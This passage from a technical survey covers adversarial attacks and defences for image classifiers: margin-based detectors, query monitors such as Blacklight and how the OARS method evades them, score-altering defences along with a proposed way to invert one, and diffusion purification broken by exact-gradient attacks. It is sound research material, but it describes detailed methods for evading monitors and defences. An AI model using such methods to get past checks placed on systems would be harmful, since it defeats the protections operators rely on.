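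The most recent attempt works with classifiers that are already trained. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider Tramèr's construction too expensive to deploy and use the network's margin instead. Let q(x) be the gap between the two highest scores, and let L be the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. For any successful L2 attack,

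q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ‖x̂ − x‖

The attacker has to reduce the clean input's margin, q(x), to zero before creating a margin for the wrong class. Since q(x) is never negative, a detector that rejects every input with a margin of √2·L·ε or less catches every attack within ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, that threshold is about 0.71.

For most ordinary networks, the provable value of L is so large that such a detector would reject almost everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L near each input, and their guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack tested, but the guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of them. A better attack might find inputs where the estimate is too low. False alarms are the larger problem. At an L2 budget of 0.5, one version flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training cut this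 to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

That last result passes Tramèr's check easily. A detector that rejects 32.2% of clean images can have an accuracy with detection of at most 67.8%, so the most it can imply is a classifier with 67.8% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25. The adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison already had 66% at the larger size of 0.85.

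### The objection that nobody can run the classifier

The obvious objection to this check is that the implied classifier is impractical to run. When the detector is a neural network, the classifier's search step is as intractable as finding an optimal attack. Robust classifiers may be hard to build only when they have to be fast. In that case, a detector could be as good as its designers claim without any breakthrough.

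Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness in this way, and that data seems to be the scarcer resource. His construction needs no more training examples than the detector did, because it uses the finished detector unchanged and adds computation only when classifying. He cites Schmidt and colleagues, who proved for an artificial task that a robust classifier needs more data than an ordinary one, however much computing power is available. They also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the network has enough capacity to be robust on them, but the robustness does not fully carry over to new images.

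Later work makes data and computation harder to separate. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with good synthetic images, the best way to use more computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. A network they trained on synthetic images alone reached 71.7% robust accuracy, so computation can evidently replace some data collection. But they used it for training, whereas the classifier in the theorem gets its extra computation only after training, when the detector's weights are fixed.

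Evidence on extra computation at inference mostly favours Tramèr. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues of defences that do extra work on each input. Under adaptive attack, none beat an ordinary fixed model, and all needed more computation. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. They added an instruction to disregard text in the picture, then used PGD to try to force a particular reply. The instruction made the attack much harder on a model with heavy adversarial training, made almost no difference on one with light adversarial training, and gave an ordinary model no protection. The benefit of extra computation at inference seems to depend on how robust training has already made the model.

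*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) comes closest in practice to the search step. Its defence changes each image by up to 8/255 to raise its likelihood under a generative model, then classifies it. This takes only five steps, far short of an exhaustive search, but attacking the defence still took so much compute that the evaluation used 512 test images.

Extra computation can help in theory. Gluch and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some tasks a defender who computes after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model of limited size. Their examples are generative tasks, in which a question has many valid answers, and they have no such result for classification. The objection therefore remains possible, but it depends on an effect that nobody has demonstrated on image classifiers.

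### Where the theorem does not apply

Because the construction ignores running time, limits that hold for every classifier, fast or slow, carry over to detectors. If classifiers for a task must trade clean accuracy for robustness, detectors must do the same at twice the budget. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved a trade-off of this kind directly for two-class problems in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*. Their result holds for any rule the classifier uses to decide when to abstain.

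Results about the computational difficulty of robust classification do not carry over to detection. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which a robust classifier exists but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn one. A fast detector for such a task would imply only a slow classifier, which is consistent with those results. Detection could therefore need much less computation than classification on some tasks. Tramèr doubts that this is true of photographs, because people easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so some efficient process for classifying them must exist.

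The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which excludes adversarial patches, where the attacker may change anything within one small block of pixels. If the attacker puts a patch in one corner and the search then alters a block in the opposite corner, the resulting image differs from the original in two places, and the guarantee of a detector built for single patches does not cover it.

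The theorem also does not cover attackers who may submit any input at all, not just a slightly altered one. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied attackers and defenders who both have limited resources. They again found detection and correction equivalent for classification. For generative tasks, they found a case where, contrary to the usual intuition, the defender can correct the answers but provably cannot detect the attacks, under cryptographic assumptions.

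Tramèr's definition of robust risk with detection does not penalise a detector for rejecting an altered input, even if the change is tiny. A detector can therefore score well under this definition and still be of little use to someone whose camera adds a little noise to every picture. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that the definition encourages systems to reject many inputs they could have classified correctly. They propose penalising each rejection by an amount that never increases with the size of the change.

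## Defences against attackers who can only send queries

An attacker who cannot see a classifier's weights has to learn about it from its outputs, usually over hundreds or thousands of queries. A query monitor checks these queries for suspiciously similar inputs, which a detector that examines one input at a time cannot do. An output-altering defence changes the returned scores to mislead the attacker, but keeps the predicted label the same.

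### How query-only attacks work

If a service returns a score for every class, the attacker can estimate the gradient. The NES attack adds random noise uᵢ, scaled by σ, to n copies of the image x and averages the results:

gradient at x ≈ (1/σn) Σᵢ L(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

The attacker gives more weight to noise that raises the loss than to noise that lowers it, so the average points roughly in the direction that increases the loss. The attacker takes a PGD step in that direction and repeats the process. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, instead changes a random square of pixels and keeps the change if the scores move towards a misclassification.

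When a service returns only a label, an attacker can use HopSkipJump. The attack starts from an image of another class and moves it towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary. The attacker then queries noisy copies of that point, which fall on both sides of the boundary, and uses their labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker steps in that direction further into the wrong class, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original, and repeats.

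Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that the HopSkipJump attack needed a median of 957 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 12,625 on an ImageNet one. Most L∞ tests of these defences allow a change of 0.05 per pixel value, or about 13/255, which is more than the usual 8/255.

### The 2019 detector and Blacklight

Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed the first such monitor in 2019. A neural network converts each image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists, and the monitor stores these lists separately for each account. It bans an account when a new query is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar queries that account has already sent.

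An attacker's obvious response is to open more accounts. Six ordinary attacks got past this detector in at least 98% of attempts in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023). Square Attack needed two accounts on average and HopSkipJump needed 21.

Blacklight keeps one store for all accounts and rejects individual queries instead of banning anyone. It handles a CIFAR-10 image as follows.

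1. Round every pixel value to a coarse scale with steps of 50, out of a range of 255.
2. Lay the values out in a line and take every run of 20 neighbours, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. Combine each run with a secret random number and hash it. Identical runs give identical hashes, while runs that differ at all give unrelated ones.
4. Keep the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint and store it.
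5. Reject the query if more than 25 of its hashes match a single earlier fingerprint.

A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB. The defender clears the store and changes the secret number about once a day.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four datasets. It detected every attack, usually within seven queries, and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. When Blacklight also rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. An attacker who waited for the daily reset after each rejection would have needed about three years in the fastest case, but could have worked on many images at once.

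Li and colleagues argued that evading the defence conflicts with the perturbation budget, because the attacker's queries must differ from one another while staying close to the original image. But the budget applies only to the final image, so the attacker can send much noisier images while searching for it.

Even within the budget, an attacker has a lot of room to alter the image. If every pixel value moves by one brightness step, about 2% of them cross a rounding boundary. If we treat the values as independent, about two-thirds of the 20-value runs stay the same, which is enough for an alarm. If every value moves by 13 steps, about 26% cross a boundary and fewer than 1% of the runs stay the same.

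### OARS

Feng and colleagues used the monitor's rejections to evade it. An attacker learns from each rejection that two queries were too similar, and can use a few trial queries to find out how different they need to be. The method, oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), modifies existing attacks such as NES.

1. Choose a noise level halfway between a low and a high limit, and send 20 noisy copies of the image.
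2. If the monitor rejects too many, search the upper half of the range next. Otherwise, search the lower half.
3. After about ten rounds, run the attack with the smallest noise level that usually gets through.
4. If the monitor still rejects a query, draw new noise and try again.

OARS adjusts the attack's step size in the same way, and limits how finely a label-only attack searches for the boundary. The attacker does not need to know which monitor is in use, or whether there is one.

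The table shows results against Blacklight on 100 images per dataset. Without OARS, all six attacks had a 0% success rate. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Answers used | CIFAR-10 success | Queries | ImageNet success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
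| QEBA | Label | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | Label | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary | Label | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

An earlier adaptive attack randomly rotated, shifted and zoomed each query. With these changes, Square Attack succeeded against Blacklight 33% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet. The other five attacks still almost always failed, because changes large enough to evade Blacklight also spoiled the information in the classifier's answers. OARS instead looks for the smallest change that avoids detection.

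Blacklight makes attacks more expensive. The NES attack needs about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 network and about 1,500 when it uses OARS to get past Blacklight. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost Feng and colleagues estimated was about $18.

They also tried to repair Blacklight. A stricter matching rule raised false positives from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. NES succeeded at least 96% of the time against two other fingerprinting methods. Square Attack succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight combined with PIHA, a similar monitor. A monitor could hide its rejections by returning random labels, but then an honest user who sent the same picture twice might get a wrong answer the second time.

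### The June 2026 redesign

Blacklight's low false positive rate comes from tests on datasets in which pictures rarely repeat. A security camera sends nearly the same picture all day, which could cause more false positives. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore added a second test based on how the classifier's answers change over time.

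The first phase resembles Blacklight but rounds values more coarsely, in steps of 80, and adds randomness to the rounding and the choice of runs. These changes also block a simple trick that Lee and colleagues found against Blacklight, in which the attacker alters one value in every block of 20 by a full rounding step so that hardly any run matches an earlier one.

The second phase begins once 15 similar queries have accumulated. It tracks the probability of the class predicted for the first query across the sequence. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so this probability should drift. The Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, checks whether successive values are correlated.

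Lee and colleagues compared the two monitors on sequences of 50 queries, with 100 sequences of each kind. The table gives the number flagged.

| Sequence | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | New design, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | New design, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| One image with random noise | 97 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera frames | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

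Blacklight could avoid these false alarms only with settings that missed about half of the attacks. The second phase is therefore an improvement for services that receive repetitive images, at least against attackers who do not know about it.

The evidence on OARS is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran OARS versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack against the first phase alone, on 20 images per dataset with up to 50,000 queries each. Neither attack succeeded. OARS had settled on noise about twice as large as it used against Blacklight, and they argue that any attack able to evade the first phase would need too much noise for the change to stay small and unnoticeable.

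This argument again applies the budget to the exploratory queries. Heavy noise does worsen gradient estimates, but the final image need not contain it. The attacks also seem to have been poorly tuned. They scored 0% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues reached 82% and 98% with the same two methods. Lee and colleagues did not try OARS with Square Attack or SurFree, which need the fewest queries. They also report no attack designed to hide the drift from the second phase. An attacker might hide it by mixing in decoys or reordering the queries.

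### Scores that point the wrong way

Output-altering defences work on the margin, M, between the top two scores. A score-based attacker tries to push M below zero. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope within each. For an interval starting at b, its linear version returns

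reported margin = 2b + τ − M

With τ = 6, a true margin of 11 is reported as 7, and a true margin of 7 is reported as 11. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 11 to 7 therefore sees the reported margin rise, and the attack seems to be failing. An attacker who knows this can maximise the reported margin instead. A second version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches so that neither maximising nor minimising the reported margin always works.

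Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, defeated much of this protection by switching direction whenever the search had stalled for 23 steps. They then proposed a replacement, published in February 2026, that cuts each interval into narrow strips and assigns them alternately to two formulas:

upper = b + hτ + (1 − h)(M − b)

lower = b + hτ − h(M − b)

With the defence's settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 10.9 becomes 11.2, 10 becomes 6.6, and 9 becomes 9.9. An attacker who reaches 10 gets stuck, because every smaller true margin down to 6 looks worse. An attacker who switches to maximising meets similar traps in the other formula.

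Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Square Attack with 2,500 queries on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly. The figures are the remaining accuracy of one of their three networks.

| Attacker's rule | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
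| Accept half of the worse steps | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense has its lowest accuracy, 60.9%, against an attack that uses simulated annealing, which accepts worse steps often at first and rarely later. Fu and colleagues present this figure as the worst case, but it mostly reflects a weak attack. The same attack leaves an undefended network at 58.1% accuracy, while ordinary Square Attack reduces that network to 1.6%.

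The two formulas allow a much better attack. In the interval from 6 to 12, the lower formula gives values up to 7.8 and the upper formula gives values from 7.8 upwards, so an attacker can tell which formula produced a reported margin. A reported margin of 6.6 must come from the lower formula, so the true margin is 6 + (7.8 − 6.6)/0.3 = 10. An attacker who knows τ and h can undo the defence after every query and run ordinary Square Attack on the true margins. Fu and colleagues did not test this attack, but it should bring accuracy close to the undefended 1.6%. They did reject a randomised version of their defence because an attacker could unmask it by repeating each query about five times.

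### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, published in October, choose the false scores by calculation. For each query, their defence computes how the true margin f depends on the pixels. It then looks for altered probabilities p̃ whose margin f̃ has a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true one:

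minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩, subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ 0.5

The defence uses an approximation because an exact solution is infeasible, then corrects the result if the top class has changed. This adds about 15% to classification time. On ImageNet, the total difference between the returned probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.58, about twice as much as with AAA. This means an average of 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others, a serious distortion for anyone who relies on the confidence scores.

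With a limit of 1,000 queries, the success rate of Square Attack under L∞ fell from 99.4% to 30.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9% to 33.8% on an ImageNet vision transformer.

The false gradient slows the attacker's search but does not reverse it. Javeri and colleagues measured average angles of about 25° to 84° between the true and false gradients during attacks on ten ImageNet images. A small step along the false gradient still helps the attacker if the angle is below 90°. At 50°, it makes 64% as much progress as a step along the true gradient, and a random search wrongly accepts or rejects about 28% of its small steps. More queries could make up for much of this, and a limit of 1,000 queries is low compared with the 100,000 that Li and colleagues allowed.

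Javeri and colleagues tested gradient confusion adaptively by combining Square Attack with either EOT or a method that reverses direction when progress stalls. On the vision transformer, the better combination succeeded 30.1% of the time, compared with 40.5% against AAA. Both combinations were weaker than ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded 33.8% of the time on the same network. EOT could not help because gradient confusion is deterministic, and averaging identical answers adds no information. The highest success rate reported against gradient confusion on this network is therefore 33.8%, which is still lower than the rate against AAA.

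### Labels, transferred examples and leaked weights

Altering scores does not defend against label-only attacks, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who suspects the scores are false can ignore them and use HopSkipJump, though this takes more queries on many tasks. Adding a query monitor would make this harder, but OARS also works with label-only attacks.

Neither kind of defence stops transferred examples, which the attacker prepares on a substitute network and submits once. Blacklight detects fewer attacks when they need very few queries. When Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who somehow knew the exact gradient and used PGD, the attack took about three queries on average and Blacklight's detection rate fell to 81%. With a single transferred image, Blacklight has nothing to compare. Li and colleagues suggest combining it with adversarial training to cover this case, while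 Feng and colleagues treat the case as a separate problem.

If the model's weights leak, these defences give no protection. The attacker can prepare the adversarial example offline and send only the finished image. A monitor that looks for near-duplicate queries then has nothing to match, and a defence that alters the output scores leaves the wrong label unchanged. Under this white-box attack, the defended system's robust accuracy is that of the classifier alone, which is close to zero for an ordinary network.

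## Cleaning the input before classification

Input-cleaning defences are meant to withstand even an attacker who has the model's weights. They apply a transformation g to each image x before passing it to the classifier f, so the output is f(g(x)). The transformation should remove the attacker's change but keep enough of the image for an ordinary classifier to recognise it. The defender does not have to retrain the classifier or predict the type of attack.

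### Fixed transformations

In 2018, Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed five transformations for ImageNet classifiers. One, random cropping and rescaling, relies mainly on randomness. The other four remove information from the image.

Bit-depth reduction rounds colour values to a coarse scale. Keeping the top three of eight bits, for example, leaves eight levels 32 brightness steps apart. If an attacker moves every value by 8 steps, about three-quarters of the values stay at the same level, but the rest jump by 32 steps.

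JPEG compression splits the image into blocks, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the finest patterns the most, which removes detail that people hardly notice, including much of a typical adversarial change.

Total-variation minimisation drops random pixels, then finds an image that matches the remaining ones while keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels small. This smooths away isolated changes.

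Image quilting rebuilds the input image from small patches of clean images, choosing patches that resemble the input and joining them where they match best. None of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier, so an attack can work only by changing which patches the system chooses.

Ordinary gradient attacks failed against all four methods. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG involve rounding, which has no usable gradient. The other two methods also lack a usable gradient, and they make random choices. Guo and colleagues could not get a white-box attack to work, and their strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy. They thought it was particularly important that the attacker did not know the random choices.

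Athalye and colleagues defeated bit-depth reduction and JPEG with BPDA, using the identity function in place of each transformation. For the two randomised methods they added EOT. Accuracy with the strongest transformation fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, and every attack made the classifier output the wrong class the attacker had chosen. Quilting may resist attacks better if the attacker does not know exactly how the system implements it.

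More recent tests of JPEG compression gave similar results. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, compressed the inputs of four ImageNet classifiers and attacked them with perturbations of up to 4/255. When the attacker ignored the compression, AutoAttack left between 8% and 38% accuracy. When the attacker accounted for the compression using BPDA, accuracy was 0% on all four. Compression also reduced accuracy on clean images, to only 45% for one classifier.

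Thermometer encoding, which Jacob Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, changes how the image is written instead of removing detail. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to stop many tiny changes from adding up, as they do in a nearly linear network. Buckman and colleagues built their own attack on the encoded values, used it for adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against pixel changes of up to about 8/255. But adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, a sign that the white-box attack was not working well. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps in the encoding with smooth ramps when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% of a network that had adversarial training but no encoding, because the encoded network had trained against a weak attack.

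### Moving the input back to a likely image

Fixed transformations apply the same operation to every image. Purification instead uses a generative model trained on clean images to learn which images are likely. If adversarial examples are unlikely images, replacing the input with a similar but more likely image should remove the attack.

PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues (2018), uses a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The defence goes through the image in order, replacing each value with the most probable one within ε of it. The original value is always in that range, because the attacker changed each value by at most ε. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with an ordinary classifier. They dismissed an attack on the complete system because the long chain of predictions makes gradients vanish and takes a lot of computation. BPDA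 avoids computing gradients through the chain, and Athalye and colleagues used it to cut accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues (2018), uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. It replaces the input with the closest image that the generator can produce:

x → G(z\*), where z\* minimises ‖G(z) − x‖

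Samangouei and colleagues tested the defence by passing gradients back through every step of this search. Their attack fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the size of the change to the input. That failure is another warning sign of gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues instead looked for misclassified images among the generator's own outputs, by minimising

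‖G(z) − x‖² + c · L(G(z))

Here L is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer. They found such an image every time, on average only 1.46 times as far from the original digit as an adversarial example for the undefended classifier. A perfect search would return this image unchanged. The real search is imprecise and tends to change it, which is how the defence kept 55% accuracy against BPDA. Purification can at best ensure that the classifier receives a plausible image, and classifiers make mistakes on plausible images too.

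### How DiffPure works

Diffusion models produce much better images than these earlier generators. They learn to remove noise from pictures, and normally create an image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which instead starts partway through this process, from a noisy copy of the input.

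1. Choose a time t\* between 0 and 1, and add the amount of noise that the model associates with that time:

   x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where α = exp(−∫β(s)ds) from 0 to t\*

2. Run the model backwards from t\* to 0 in steps of Δ = 0.001. Each step is

   x ← x + ½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)]Δ + √(β(t)Δ) · ε′

3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Here ε and ε′ are fresh random noise, and β(t) is a fixed schedule that sets how quickly noise builds up. The function s is a neural network trained to estimate the direction in which a noisy image becomes more likely. The system calls it once per step, so t\* = 0.1 means 100 calls.

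With the usual schedule, α is about 0.90 at t\* = 0.1. The system scales the pixel values down by about 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. An attack at 8/255 changes each value by at most 0.063 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest change the attack can make.

That comparison makes the defence look stronger than it is, because random noise mostly cancels out over the whole image, while an attacker's change does not. In the earlier example, an attacker could shift a weighted sum over 3,072 pixel values by 9.5, but noise of this size would typically shift it by only about 0.9. The reverse process therefore has to remove most of the attack.

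### How much noise to add

A larger t\* hides more of the attacker's change but also more of the picture. Nie and colleagues proved two results about this choice. The first is that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as noise is added, though it does not establish how close they are by time t\*. The second limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With high probability,

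‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C + γ · C′, where γ = ½∫β(s)ds from 0 to t\*

C depends on the number of pixels and the required probability, and C′ depends on the largest output of the network s. The last two terms grow with t\* to account for the damage noise does to the picture. But the first term, the size of the attacker's change, never shrinks, so the bound does not guarantee that purification removes an attack. The bound is also loose. For a CIFAR-10 image at t\* = 0.1, the second term alone is above 26, while an attacker's change at 8/255 has a length of at most 3.5.

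Nie and colleagues therefore chose t\* by experiment. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised accuracy under an attack using BPDA and EOT from 77.4% to 81.4%. They used 0.1 for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet.

DiffPure's main result was 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. This was 4.7 points higher than the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data, and would still be close to the record today. The protection also seemed to extend to other kinds of attack. A smaller network trained against L∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under those attacks, 19.2% under L2 attacks and 4.8% under StAdv, which slightly warps the image. With ordinary training and DiffPure, the same network kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%.

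### Why the gradient was hard to compute

Computing a gradient through a neural network normally requires storing the intermediate results of the forward calculation. DiffPure runs a large network about 100 times per image, and the memory needed grows with every run. Designers of earlier purifiers had faced the same problem and used BPDA or query-only attacks instead. *DiffAttack* (2023) names memory, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients as the reasons standard attacks had failed on diffusion purifiers.

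Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs very little memory. It solves a second equation that runs from the purified image back to the noisy one, rebuilding the intermediate images and computing the gradient along the way. The gradient is accurate only if the rebuilt images are, and small numerical errors can accumulate. Nie and colleagues tested the method on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer and found that smaller steps gave smaller errors. That result is weak evidence that the method is accurate for an image with thousands of values and a neural network at every step.

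DiffPure also passed a standard check for gradient masking. On one classifier, accuracy was 85.4% under the query-only Square Attack and 70.6% under the white-box attack, which uses gradients. This shows only that the attack with gradients was stronger than the one without them.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, got more useful gradients by computing the attack on a shortened diffusion process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The gradient of this shorter process fits in memory. They then tested the resulting image on the full defence. Although the gradient is approximate, PGD with EOT reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used the adjoint method.

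The choice of attack also affected measured robustness. With the shortened process, robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, so Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for these defences. They also compared BPDA with attacks that take gradients through the defence itself, or through a shortened version when the full one needed too much memory. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

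| Defence | BPDA | Gradients through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

GDMP is a diffusion purifier that guides each reverse step towards the original input. ADP takes small noisy steps towards more likely images, and DISCO rebuilds the image with a learned function, without diffusion. After BPDA broke PixelDefend, many researchers treated it as the strongest attack on any purifier. But using the identity function in place of the purifier when computing gradients, as BPDA does here, leaves out how the purifier's output changes with its input, and an attacker on these three defences needs that information.

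### Errors in the exact gradients

Checkpointing makes it possible to compute exact gradients. The computer stores only the image after each reverse step. During backpropagation, it reruns the steps one at a time to recover their intermediate results, and discards those results after using them. This takes one extra forward pass and far less memory than storing all the intermediate results.

Several teams had done this, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found mistakes in the existing code in *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025). One was a rounding error. The software library and the checkpointing code stored the time t in different number formats, so they called the network at slightly different times. At DiffPure's usual setting, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself. In guided purifiers such as GDMP, the input affects the result through both the noisy image and the guidance, and earlier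 code had left out the second route. Many tests had also averaged over only 10 to 20 random draws, although the gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64.

The missing gradient path was most damaging in tests of MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its designers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which the software does not compute by default. Without them, no gradient reached the input. Kassis and colleagues restored the path, and accuracy fell to 25.78% even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

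Correcting the code made less difference to DiffPure's reported accuracy than one might expect. Under the usual test, which purifies the finished adversarial example once, the corrected attack left 48.05% accuracy. An earlier team had reported 62.11% using a faulty implementation of exact gradients, but Lee and Kim's approximation and *DiffAttack* had both already lowered accuracy to about 47%. The further fall in DiffPure's reported accuracy came mainly from a change in the test.

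### Steering the purifier

Designers had pictured a diffusion purifier as a fixed projection onto natural images, which an attacker could only try to slip past. Kassis and colleagues argue that an ordinary gradient attack changes what the purifier produces. The probability that the complete system gives a wrong answer to x is

Q(x) = Σ P(purifier outputs u, given x) · P(classifier is wrong about u), summing over possible outputs u

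(For continuous images, the sum is an integral.) The second factor does not depend on x, because the classifier's answer depends only on the purifier's output u. The attacker can therefore increase Q only through the first factor, by making some outputs more likely and others less likely. The attacker can do this because the network s receives an image derived from x at every step, and s has weaknesses like any other neural network.

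The argument is correct, but it applies to any random preprocessing step and does not show how far an attacker can shift the outputs. Kassis and colleagues describe the attack as modifying the purifier's parameters, but it changes only the network's inputs, not its weights. The case against DiffPure therefore depends more on their experiments than on the theorem.

Nie and colleagues attacked the purifier alone, trying to make its output differ as much as possible from its input, and the classifier was still 85.0% accurate. When they used the same search method against the purifier and classifier together, accuracy was 75.9%. Disturbing the purifier is not enough, because the attacker also needs the classifier's gradient to know which outputs to aim for.

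### One purification or a vote

DiffPure gives a different output each time it runs, so testing each adversarial example once is a poor measure of the defence's robustness. An attacker who can resubmit an image needs purification to fail only once. If it fails 20% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Kassis and colleagues therefore used two stricter measures. In the first, from an earlier attack called DiffHammer, the attack succeeds if any of N purified copies is misclassified at any step. The second also changes the defence, which now classifies N purified copies and returns the most common answer, so the attacker has to fool more of them. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack with exact gradients on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

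| Purified copies | DiffPure, any error counts | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, any error counts | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

The figures in the "any error" columns are hard to compare with those for ordinary classifiers because they combine the effect of the attack with the defence's own unreliability. The attack runs for up to 100 steps, so with ten copies the system has about 1,000 chances to make a mistake. An image that the system misclassified only 0.5% of the time, even without an attack, would almost certainly count as broken. Clean accuracy comes from only one purification of each image. The low figures still describe a real danger for a service that lets people resubmit images without limit.

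Majority voting removes much of that unreliability. With 128 copies, it also raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.06% to 92.19%. The defence did better against attack too, even though the attacker in that test was better informed, averaging gradients over 128 copies instead of 10.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, DiffPure with voting over eight copies had 29.69% accuracy on one classifier and 32.81% on another. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39% and 43.18% for the same two classifier designs with a single purification.

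Kassis and colleagues also reran two attacks designed for diffusion purifiers, this time with correct gradients, and concluded that neither improved on plain AutoAttack. With ten votes, the better of the two reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 38.28%, compared with 39.45% under AutoAttack, a difference of three images out of 256. When a single error counted as a failure, DiffHammer reduced accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% under AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues attributed this to random variation, but a gap of 18 images is large for that explanation.

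### A low-frequency attack

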